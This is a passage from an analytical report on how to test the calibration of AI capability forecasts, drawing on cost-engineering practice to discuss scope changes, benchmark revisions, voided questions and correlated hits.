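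Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and Taylor marks this as mostly false. In 2025 Musk forecast that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Taken literally, "for sure" means a 100% probability by the end of 2026, although few people would hold a speaker to that.

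Anthropic has made a point forecast that "powerful AI" will emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can reason through tasks that take days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this forecast more precise and estimated the chance of it coming true at about 6%. Redwood's version is easier to score because it has a probability. Anthropic's date is also earlier than most of the two-to-four-year range that its chief executive gave in the same year. Before the outcome is clear, a tester would have to decide whether the date or the range counts as Anthropic's forecast.

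Point forecasts can show bias. If most of the events happen later than forecast, the forecasters expected progress to be too fast. But the errors don't show coverage, just as overruns in rail projects don't, because a forecaster who was three months out might have had a margin of two weeks or two years in mind. Even the evidence of bias depends on how the forecasts were chosen. Taylor found that most of the evaluated predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

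### Company targets

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, while Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, treated it as a plan.

A target describes what a company is trying to do. A manager may set a target that the team has a 30% chance of meeting, to make people work harder, or one that the team can hardly miss, to reassure investors. Unless the company also publishes the probability of meeting it, missing a target doesn't show that anyone forecast badly.

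On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met, "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) noted that the company had used its own metrics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The data OpenAI published leave room for argument. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Whether such a system counts as an intern depends on how much help "under human direction" allows.

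OpenAI set this goal, chose the measurements and announced the result, whereas Norway's scheme uses outside reviewers. Even if OpenAI's judgement is fair, it can't be used to measure bias, because a company that grades its own target can adjust the standard to fit what it has built, or coverage, because the goal had no range.

Anthropic's thresholds have the same problem. One is a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI began to help. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Anthropic judged this threshold not yet met but was less confident than before. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei said of a different threshold, the third of Anthropic's AI safety levels, that "we may actually hit that this year". Anthropic did move to that level in 2025, but his statement would have been true even if it hadn't.

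An outsider could still turn OpenAI's 2028 target into a test. Fortune describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. The outsider could write down now what evidence would show that a system can do this, name a judge who does not work for OpenAI, and ask the company's staff for their probability that the judge will find the evidence sufficient.

### What can be said about lab staff

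None of the lab-staff forecasts above has a confidence level, two clear limits and a known outcome. We therefore don't know the coverage of lab staff's ranges and can't tell from these statements whether they are overconfident or well calibrated. The point forecasts tend to predict too much progress too soon, but only a handful have resolved, and reporters and critics remembered them because they were bold.

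Staff may well make better forecasts in private. A company that plans its spending on computers years ahead has good reason to ask its researchers for ranges. If it kept dated records of their answers, it could run this test on its own forecasts. Until a company publishes such a record, the best material comes from people near the labs who have written down many numerical forecasts at once.

### A worked example: AI 2027

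*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster. A test of the scenario is therefore evidence about one former lab employee and several colleagues, but provides little evidence about people who work at the labs today.

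The scenario contains enough numbers to mark, and in early 2026 its authors marked the ones for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 100% means that progress was on schedule, and 50% means that it was half as fast as in the scenario. Some of the results were:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
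| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | A curve in a published graph | 66% of the pace of that curve |

The authors put the overall pace at about 65%. They combined the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected equal treatment because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the result by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they graded the scenario again later in 2026, using different measures, they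 put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%.

Two of the low marks are partly due to errors in the authors' starting points. The published graph of task lengths contained a mistake. The pace was 104% of the curve their model should have produced, but a strict tester would keep the 66%, because the mistaken curve was the forecast readers saw. The authors had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. They later lowered that figure, so by the end of the year the speed-up had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. One of the authors told a reader on the AI Futures Project site that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

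The 65% is the actual pace of progress relative to the scenario's, not the share of predictions that came true, so it can't be compared with a confidence level of 80%. If the authors had stated an 80% confidence range for the pace, 65% would have fallen inside a range of 50% to 120% of the scenario's pace but outside a range of 80% to 120%. The scenario describes one path with no range around it, so the grading can show how far reality was from that path but not whether the authors were overconfident.

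It is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the authors' median forecasts were somewhat later than the dates in the scenario. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Taylor puts the rough median of the authors' April 2025 forecasts at 2028. The project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, coding would be fully automated in late 2027, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both dates are close to the 2028 median, so progress could be well behind the scenario and still match the authors' median forecast.

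Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, did publish ranges elsewhere. Using the more complex of their two models, Lifland gave an 80% range of 2025 to some time after 2050 for the first superhuman coder, and Jurkovic gave a range of 2025 to 2044. These ranges have a confidence level and a defined event, but both would be hits whether the superhuman coder arrived in 2027 or 2043, so a hit would be weak evidence of calibration. They also concern the same event and will resolve together.

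Forecasters revise their dates, so a tester must choose which version to score. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By then the milestone had changed to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. If the tester counted each update as a separate forecast, one event could count as a dozen hits or a dozen misses.

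### Sorting forecasts into classes

Cost engineers would not judge a Class 5 estimate by the record of Class 1 estimates, and AI forecasts need a similar division. For an AI forecast, the equivalent of project definition is how precisely the forecaster defined the target. A tester can use three grades:

- **Measured:** a published test or statistic gives the outcome.
- **Described:** the forecaster says in words what AI will do, and someone has to judge whether it has.
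- **Named:** the forecast uses a label, such as AGI, without saying what would count.

The tester also has to record the horizon, the time between the forecast and its deadline. This needs its own scale because the precision of a target doesn't determine how far away it is. METR, for example, said in 2025 that models would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expected models to succeed half the time at two-week tasks around the start of 2028. Both forecasts concern a quantity that METR measures, and both take years to resolve. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also looked several years ahead in 2025, but said only that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029.

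| Target | Up to one year | One to three years | More than three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | SWE-bench Verified score in *AI 2027* | Greenblatt on two-week tasks | METR on month-long projects |
| Described | Amodei on AI-written code; OpenAI's intern | Clark on automated AI research; OpenAI's researcher | Amodei on Nobel-level models |
| Named | No example above | Legg and Musk | Altman |

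Forecasts in the bottom row should stay out of a coverage test, like the "Class 10" estimates for which AACE gives no accuracy range.

Pooling the other rows can make badly calibrated forecasts look well calibrated. Suppose a tester has 40 ranges, all with 80% confidence. Thirty are for benchmark scores within a year, and 29 of these are hits. Ten are for milestones several years away, and three of these are hits. The total is 32 hits out of 40, or exactly 80%, even though the benchmark ranges were too wide. A government that relied on that 80% when planning for a distant milestone would be badly misled, because only 30% of the milestone ranges were hits.

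Pooling short-term and long-term forecasts can also make one group look better than another just because it made more short-term ones. Suppose lab staff and professional forecasters are equally skilled, and the 80% ranges of both groups contain 85% of outcomes within a year and 45% of later ones. If four-fifths of the professionals' forecasts are for the coming year, their overall coverage is 77%. If only a fifth of the lab staff's forecasts are for the coming year, their coverage is 53%.

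The tester should define the classes before looking at any outcomes, and should keep them few. Nine classes with two forecasts each would be too small to test calibration, and a small collection may support only a split between measured targets within a year and everything else. Forecasts for the coming year will dominate any test run soon, because most of the others have not reached their deadlines. Good coverage on those one-year forecasts would not make Clark's 60% for 2028 more trustworthy.

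## Deciding whether the outcome matches the scope that was forecast

An accuracy range applies to one scope. If an estimator states a range for a plant with one production unit and the owner builds two, the final cost is for a different plant. The same problem arises when someone forecasts the score of an AI system working without tools, and a system with a calculator then sets the record. Before counting a hit or a miss, a tester has to decide whether to use the outcome as it stands, adjust it to the original scope, or leave the forecast out. Such normalisation is often fair, but a tester can also use it to excuse almost any miss.

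### What cost engineers take out of the final cost

The best guide to what belongs in a range is the definition of contingency in AACE International's *Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination Using Expected Value* (2021). Contingency covers omissions, estimating errors, minor price changes and "design developments and changes within the scope". It excludes major changes of scope, extraordinary events, general price rises and currency movements. Major changes of scope are changes to what the plant produces, its capacity, the size of its buildings or its location. If the estimators built their range on this definition, the tester should take the excluded items out of the final cost and leave everything else in.

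Extra material may or may not reflect a change in scope. Suppose an estimator allowed for 1,000 tonnes of steel and the finished design of the same plant needs 1,200. The extra 200 tonnes come from an estimating error or from design development, so the tester keeps their cost in the outcome being compared with the forecast. If the extra steel is needed because the owner asked for a larger plant, the tester removes its cost. The tester therefore has to know why the quantity changed, which is hard to establish from records as patchy as the Norwegian change logs.

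It is less clear how to treat extraordinary events. AACE explains contingency with the example of a risk that has a 10% chance of costing $10,000, which adds $1,000 to the budget. Ten such risks add $10,000, enough to pay for one of them. This works for many modest risks, but a tenth of the cost of a disaster is little help when the disaster happens. AACE therefore suggests that a separate management reserve might cover risks with extreme impact. Even if disasters are funded separately, an owner who asks what a plant might cost probably wants to hear about them. Hollmann notes that AACE's typical bands exclude "extreme" risks, so a test of those bands should exclude disasters too. For a test of one project's own range, whether to exclude them depends on which risks its analysts included.

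Public agencies that publish cost overruns tend to adjust only for prices. The UK Government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which a consultancy prepared for the transport department, restates each final cost in the currency and prices of its estimate. It then divides the final cost by the estimate, so the cost of anything the owner added after the estimate counts as overrun.

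Two details of that method can change the result substantially. The consultants measure overruns from the base estimate, without contingency, so the invented plant's overrun at a final cost of $118 million would be 31% instead of 18%. They also adjust prices with an index for the whole economy, so if construction prices rise faster than other prices, the difference counts as part of the overrun.

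### A miss that becomes a hit

Suppose the invented plant, with its 80% range of $85 million to $125 million, finally costs $140 million. The owner added a second production unit for $12 million while construction was under way. Inflation added $10 million to the cost of the original plant. (The tester must not count inflation on the new unit as well, or some of the money will come out twice.)

| What the tester takes out | Adjusted cost | Result |
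|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 million | Miss |
| Inflation only | $130 million | Miss |
| Added unit only | $128 million | Miss |
| Both | $118 million | Hit |

The hit depends on both adjustments, so the tester needs good evidence for each. A published price index is enough for inflation. For the second unit, the tester needs a dated instruction from the owner, because the estimator may have left out a unit that the original plant needed to work. Contingency should cover such an omission, so the $12 million would stay in and the adjusted cost would be $130 million.

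The same reasoning can turn a hit into a miss. Suppose another plant with the same range cost $118 million, but the owner had dropped a $10 million storage area from the design, perhaps to stay within the budget. The plant that the estimator priced would have cost about $128 million. Testers are less likely to look for this kind of change because they see no reason to investigate a hit.

### Whether forecasters should foresee growth in scope

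Researchers have argued for years over how far growth in scope excuses an overrun. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, accept that changes of scope cause overruns but deny that they are the root cause. They argue that planners know projects tend to grow but underestimate the growth on project after project, some because they are too optimistic and others because a low figure wins funding. When the project grows and its cost rises, people blame the growth because it is visible. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) repeats this argument, and *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) extends it to schedules, ground conditions and market prices. If this argument is right, a tester who subtracts the cost of added scope from the final cost removes the error that the test should find.

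The best evidence for this view is that most of the errors are underestimates. If growth surprised honest planners, their estimates should be too high about as often as too low. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, 86% of transport projects cost more than estimated, far too many for chance to explain. Flyvbjerg (2006) adds in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years, although professionals should learn from honest mistakes. Some planners have also admitted in interviews that they knew a budget was too low.

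Part of the lopsidedness could arise without bias. Costs can rise much further than they can fall, so if planners state the most likely cost instead of the P50, more than half of their projects will overrun. But this effect is too small to explain why 86% did. To produce that share on its own under a lognormal distribution, a common model for lopsided quantities, one project in ten would have to cost at least four times the median. Real overruns are much less spread out. In the UK Government data, 80% of rail projects finished no more than 60% above the base estimate.

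Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject optimism and deceit as the explanation for cost overruns. Their strongest objection is that Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the budget at the decision to build, which may inflate them. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure from the contract instead. The project can change a good deal between the two. If a council approves a tram line and then adds two stops because residents ask for them, counting the cost of the stops as an overrun would make the council's decision look like a bad estimate, even though the estimator may have priced the original line correctly.

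*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports Love's view that bias and misrepresentation alone cannot explain why transport projects overrun, and that scope and content deserve more attention. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui go further, arguing that the data behind the psychological explanation rest on "methodological artifacts".

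Still, measuring from a later starting point doesn't balance overruns with underruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Love and others in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects overran, even when measured from the contract. Hollmann's median overrun of 21% for large process plants already excludes major changes of scope. So growth in scope can't fully explain overruns, though we can't tell from either figure how much of the usual overrun it accounts for. Hollmann doesn't fully agree with Flyvbjerg either. He thinks process companies can reduce optimism by approving projects in stages, and that the need to make a profit helps.

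In a test of coverage, much of the dispute depends on what the range was for. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that no single starting point is right for every purpose, and that the contract budget is the right one for judging contractors. They use the earlier budget because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had good information. Hollmann makes a similar distinction between a contractor, whose contingency covers only the work in the contract, and the owner, who pays for everything. If a parliament asks what a railway will finally cost, the range should allow for extra stations, but an estimator's range for one fixed design need not.

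People want AI forecasts for both purposes. A government that wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2028 is in the parliament's position, because it will have to deal with whatever happens. Someone who forecasts a score on one test under fixed rules is more like the estimator with a fixed design.

### Questions that people read in different ways

A cost engineer can subtract the cost of an added unit because the unit has a price. Nobody knows how many points a calculator generally adds to an AI system's score, so with AI forecasts the tester usually has to choose between two possible outcomes or leave the question out.

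*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what a score depends on besides the model: the test and its version, the instructions or software around the model, the computing budget, the scoring method and the date. This list could serve as the scope document for an AI forecast. If any item the forecaster specified was different when the result was produced, the scope has changed.

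Tools caused a disagreement of this kind over MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The research group that built it had commissioned forecasts of the best score in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. By the 2023 deadline the record was 69.6%. That August, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The disagreement was over whether this score counted towards the forecasts that were still open. Someone had ruled out calculators in a comment on Metaculus in early 2022, but the question's text apparently didn't mention the ban.

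There was a good reason for a ban on tools, since the competitions forbid calculators and the researchers had tested people without them. A program can try a thousand answers and pick the one that works, so a high score may show only that the model can write a short script. But a forecaster who read just the question had no reason to exclude such a system. The fairest approach is to follow the text that every forecaster saw, accept the 84.3% for the main count, and report the best score without tools next to it. If the organisers had put the ban in the question before anyone forecast, only the score without tools would count.

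A written rule settled a similar case without any argument. The paper with the 69.6% result also described a method that improved performance by about 10%. That method used training data that the forecasting rules did not allow, so the result stayed at 69.6%.

Forecasters may also misread a clear question. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning their rate of revenue at that point scaled up to a year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Anyone who thought the question meant total revenue for the year would have given too low a figure. Of the 33 forecasters who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 were vague.

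The survey also gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, because the part for OpenAI came from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the newer figure, still far below the result. The outdated figure explains part of the error, but a tester should still count the whole error, just as a cost engineer counts an estimator's mistakes, because forecasters could have looked up newer revenue figures and a range should allow for the chance that a starting figure is wrong.

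### Tests that change or run only in part

RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning tasks. A score of 0 on a task means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 is the level that human experts set. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was an average of 1.1, and the result was 1.13. However, that result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, so the close match could be misleading.

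The two missing tasks could have changed the model's average a lot. The average would have been 0.81 if the model had scored 0 on both, and 1.09 if it had matched the experts on both. Epoch AI also lists the highest possible score for each task. If the model had scored the two highest of these on the missing tasks, its average would have been 1.53. A range of 0.7 to 1.6 would therefore be a hit whatever the model scored on those tasks. A range of 0.9 to 1.3 might be a hit or a miss, so a tester should leave it out of the main count unless the rules allowed a partial run.

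A forecast is also harder to check if the test has been revised since the forecast was made. METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure of task length with version 1.1, and Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both. Where one model's length was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as great on the new one. A tester therefore cannot convert an old forecast by multiplying it by a constant, which would work if the new version had made every length 20% greater.

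This makes old forecasts hard to convert. An eightfold increase forecast on version 1.0 would correspond to about a twelvefold increase on version 1.1, but with only seven models in the comparison, it could be anything from roughly eightfold to eighteenfold. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple conversion would take about 31 models measured on both versions. It would be better to keep running the old version until the forecasts that refer to it have resolved. If METR or another organisation can't do this, the tester should include the conversion's uncertainty in the result, and call the forecast undecided if the converted outcome might fall on either side of a limit.

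The difficulty is greater when one test replaces another. Costa also compared six models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A simple conversion between the scores worked on some mathematical scales but not on others. MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so a forecast about MMLU should not be resolved using MMLU-Pro scores just because companies have switched to the newer test.

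### A category that disappears

Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measure it depends on is dropped. In 2023 OpenAI began to rate the risk from its models in four areas, each as low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 survey asked for the probability that each rating would rise by the end of the year. For persuasion, the ability of a model to change people's minds, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance of a rise from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, and the survey's organisers voided the question.

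A strict reader could have resolved the persuasion question as "no", because the rating never reached "high". With only four questions, that choice noticeably changes the result. The other three ratings all rose. The median probabilities for those rises were 60%, 30% and 65%, so the forecasters expected about 1.6 of them. If persuasion counts as a "no", the forecasters expected about two rises in four questions and got three. They look a little too cautious either way, but less so when persuasion is included.

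Voiding the question was the better decision because, once OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion, the lack of a high rating did not show how persuasive its models were. But companies do rewrite their safety frameworks, and one might drop a category whose rating was about to rise, so a tester should publish the voided questions with their forecasts. A forecaster who expects a question to be voided can help by stating the probability of that separately.

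### Results that change or arrive late

OSWorld tests whether AI can carry out simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first reported that the best score at the end of 2025 was 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the revision doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. If a forecaster's 80% range had been 50% to 70%, the revision would have moved the result outside it.

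A tester should accept a correction if it describes more accurately what had been achieved by the deadline. A score obtained afterwards, by running a newer model or putting better software around an old one, is a different outcome. The two are easy to confuse when an organisation updates a leaderboard without saying when each system ran. The rules should also set a date, perhaps three months after the deadline, when the outcome becomes final. Otherwise, a tester who dislikes a result can keep waiting for a correction.

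Publication dates can matter even more. Professional forecasters had predicted a record of 12.7% on MATH by the first deadline, 30 June 2022. The record stood at about 7% until that day, when researchers published a score of 50.3%, apparently by coincidence. The forecasters had therefore underestimated progress by nearly 38 points. If the researchers had published a day later, the forecast would have been about six points too high.

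A sudden jump in scores just before the forecast date is no reason to adjust the outcome, because the forecasters had to predict the best score on that date and such a jump was possible. Similarly, an estimator can't take the added cost of a late steel delivery out of the final cost just because the steel nearly came on time. Ranges for a benchmark with few past results should be wide enough to allow for a jump. The tester only has to decide in advance whether "by 30 June" includes that day, and whether the publication date or the test date counts.

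### Scores that nobody publishes

AI companies test models before releasing them and don't publish every result. One participant in a forecasting tournament avoided its MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Outside testers don't evaluate every model either. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten the RE-Bench result if someone had evaluated them. The best public score is therefore only a lower limit on what AI systems could do at the time.

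If the question asks for the highest published score, the public record is the outcome, and the forecaster has to predict what companies will choose to publish. Some forecasters tried to do this for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. They expected companies not to publish high scores, which might draw attention to dangerous abilities, and this probably contributed to a median forecast 20 points below the result. Their misjudgement of the companies' behaviour should still be counted as a forecasting error.

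If a forecast is about the best score any existing system could get, public scores can prove it wrong but almost never right. For a range of 60% to 85%, a published score of 88% proves a miss, because the true best is at least that high. A published score of 70% doesn't prove a hit, since an unreleased model might have scored 90%, and a published score of 50% leaves both a hit and a miss possible. If a tester counts only the certain cases, coverage will therefore be close to zero however good the ranges are. Unless someone gains access to the unreleased models, the tester should leave out all forecasts of this kind, including the certain misses.

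### Discredited tests and broken conditions

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so a tester can't correct for both without knowing the size of each effect.

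The survey's median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%. Even before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the shortfall. It found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, and it estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. If that estimate was right, a score of 88% was achievable.

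In a test of score forecasts, 80.9% should count as the outcome, because the question was about the score on this benchmark, even with its faults. If a forecaster used the score to support a claim about how well AI can program, the faults do matter, and the tester should look for other evidence. Forecasts with later deadlines need more care, because companies may stop reporting results on a benchmark that has lost its reputation. The best published score would then stay the same while the models improved, and a tester should not mistake that for a slowdown in AI progress.

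Governments can also change the conditions under which a forecast was made. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. If a forecast had concerned the best model available to the public on 30 June, neither would have counted, because they returned a day too late. The withdrawal would not have affected a forecast of the highest score published by that date, because it did not erase earlier results. A 19-day absence would also hardly matter to a forecast of a milestone expected within several years.

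AACE's exclusion of extraordinary events should excuse a forecast upset by a government order only if the forecaster stated the condition in advance, for instance by writing "assuming that no government restricts the release of models". A forecast with no stated conditions covers whatever happens, including what governments do. If a stated condition fails, the tester should void the forecast even when the outcome fell inside the range.

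### A rule for deciding

A comparison is unfair if the outcome is for a different question from the one the forecaster answered. This happens when a system uses tools that the written rules forbid, a new version replaces the test, nobody runs part of the test, the category no longer exists, or a stated condition isn't met. Anything that changes the answer but not the question is ordinary uncertainty, which the range should have covered. That includes sudden jumps in scores, new training methods, the timing of announcements, companies' decisions about what to publish, and mistakes in the forecaster's own starting figures.

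The tester should write the adjustments down before seeing any outcome, preferably in the question itself. For a benchmark, the text might read:

> The outcome is the highest score that any organisation publishes by the end of 31 December 2027 on version 2 of the test, with all tasks run and any tools allowed. Corrections published by 31 March 2028 count if they concern results from before the deadline. If the test's owner withdraws it before the deadline, the question is void.

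Someone who tests old forecasts usually knows many of the results already, so another person can decide whether each outcome matches the scope that was forecast. The tester gives that person the question and a description of what changed, but hides the forecast range and the score so that they can't tell whether an adjustment would put the result inside the range.

The same adjustments must apply to hits and misses. Suppose a tester has 23 forecasts with 80% ranges and voids three. Thirteen of the remaining 20 are hits, which is 65% coverage. The tester then checks the seven misses for changes of scope and finds three that become hits after adjustment. Coverage is now 16 out of 20, exactly the stated 80%. But when the tester checks the original 13 hits in the same way, two become misses. Coverage after adjusting both groups is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

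The tester should report both the 65% and the 70%, and list every forecast that was counted differently in the two figures, with the reason. Readers who agree with Flyvbjerg that forecasters should foresee changes of scope will give more weight to the 65%, and readers who agree with Love will prefer the 70%.

The void forecasts also need checking, because awkward cases are easy to drop. Flyvbjerg and colleagues criticise an Australian study for removing 56 of 542 projects as outliers. All 56 had very large overruns, so removing them made overruns look rarer and smaller than they were. Including the three void forecasts would put adjusted coverage at 61% if all three were misses and 74% if all three were hits.

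## Counting hits and judging what the count shows

In the invented set of 20 forecasts with 80% ranges, coverage was 65% before the adjustments for scope and 70% after them. Both figures are below 80%, but a calibrated forecaster could also score that low by chance, so the tester needs to know how often that would happen.

### The binomial test

If the forecaster is calibrated, each 80% range has a 0.8 chance of a hit. Assume for now that the forecasts are independent, so that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another any more likely. The chance of exactly k hits in n ranges is then

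C(n, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n ranges are the hits. For five hits in ten this gives 252 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or 2.6%. Adding the chances of four, three, two, one and no hits brings the total to 3.3%. Statisticians call this calculation a binomial test. The table gives the results for ten 80% ranges and for twenty 90% ranges.

| Misses | Chance with ten 80% ranges | Chance with twenty 90% ranges |
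|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 62% | 61% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 32% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 13% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 4% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1% |

The columns are similar because a calibrated forecaster expects two misses in both. Testing 90% ranges therefore takes about twice as many forecasts as testing 80% ranges.

By convention, researchers start to doubt that a result is due to luck when luck alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. On the invented set, a calibrated forecaster would get 13 or fewer hits out of 20 about 9% of the time, and 14 or fewer about 20% of the time. Neither count is low enough to show overconfidence, so the argument over scope changes hardly matters here.

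Small tests also miss real faults. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run. A tester who treats five or fewer hits in ten forecasts as a sign of overconfidence would catch this forecaster only 37% of the time. With 50 forecasts and a cutoff of 34 hits, the tester would catch the forecaster 90% of the time and wrongly flag a calibrated one only 3% of the time. Smaller faults take more forecasts to detect. Norway's cost frames had about 28 overruns in 111 projects, when about 17 were expected. If the projects were independent, calibrated frames would produce that many overruns well under 1% of the time.

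Showing that ranges are too wide is even harder, because a calibrated forecaster can get a perfect score by chance. The probability is 11% for ten hits out of ten with 80% ranges, and 12% for twenty out of twenty with 90% ranges.

The 3% is the chance that a calibrated forecaster gets five or fewer hits, though people often misread it as the chance that a forecaster with such a record is calibrated. That second chance also depends on how common calibrated forecasters are. If half of all forecasters are calibrated and the other half have a true coverage of 60%, someone with exactly five hits in ten has about a 12% chance of being calibrated. A tester who examines many people will also find some bad records among the calibrated forecasters. If 20 calibrated forecasters give ten ranges each, the chance that at least one gets five or fewer hits is about even.

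### Forecasts that succeed or fail together

Forecasts of AI benchmarks are not independent. If a company releases a much better model in December, the model may set records on ten benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect it could miss on all ten.

In the extreme case, a forecaster's 80% ranges all hit in four years out of five and all miss in the fifth. Coverage over many years is 80%, as it should be. But coverage in any single year is either 100% or 0%, so testing 20 ranges from that year is no more informative than testing one.

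Most cases lie between this and full independence, and a formula from survey statistics covers them. For independent forecasts, the variance of coverage, which measures how much it fluctuates by chance, shrinks in proportion to n, the number of forecasts. If the hits have an average correlation of r, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. That is the same variance as a smaller number of independent forecasts would have, namely

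n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 forecasts and r = 0.3, this is 20 / 6.7, or about three.

| Average correlation between hits | 10 forecasts count for | 20 forecasts count for | 100 forecasts count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The number in the table can never exceed 1/r, however many forecasts the tester collects. At r = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, so adding 80 more benchmarks for the same year would barely raise it. For 20 ranges at the 80% level, the standard error of coverage (the typical size of its chance fluctuations) is 9 percentage points if the ranges are independent and 23 points if r = 0.3. With the larger error, coverage of 50% would not be unusual for a calibrated forecaster.

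Construction projects have shared causes too, such as steel prices or a method that all the estimators learned. Even a correlation of 0.05 between projects would mean that the 69 in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* give only as much information as about 16 independent ones. But cost engineers remove general price rises from the final cost before counting, which takes out one of the largest shared causes. A tester of AI forecasts can't remove the general pace of progress in the same way, because that pace is what people are trying to forecast. Construction projects also finish in different years and on different sites, while many benchmark questions close on the same 31 December and one model may hold the record on several of them.

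AI models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 versions of AI models scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical orders). Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 in its own collection. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, were almost as strongly correlated (0.68) as those of the same kind (0.79), so choosing a more varied set helps less than one might hope. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single capability number reproduces most of the differences between models across 39 benchmarks.

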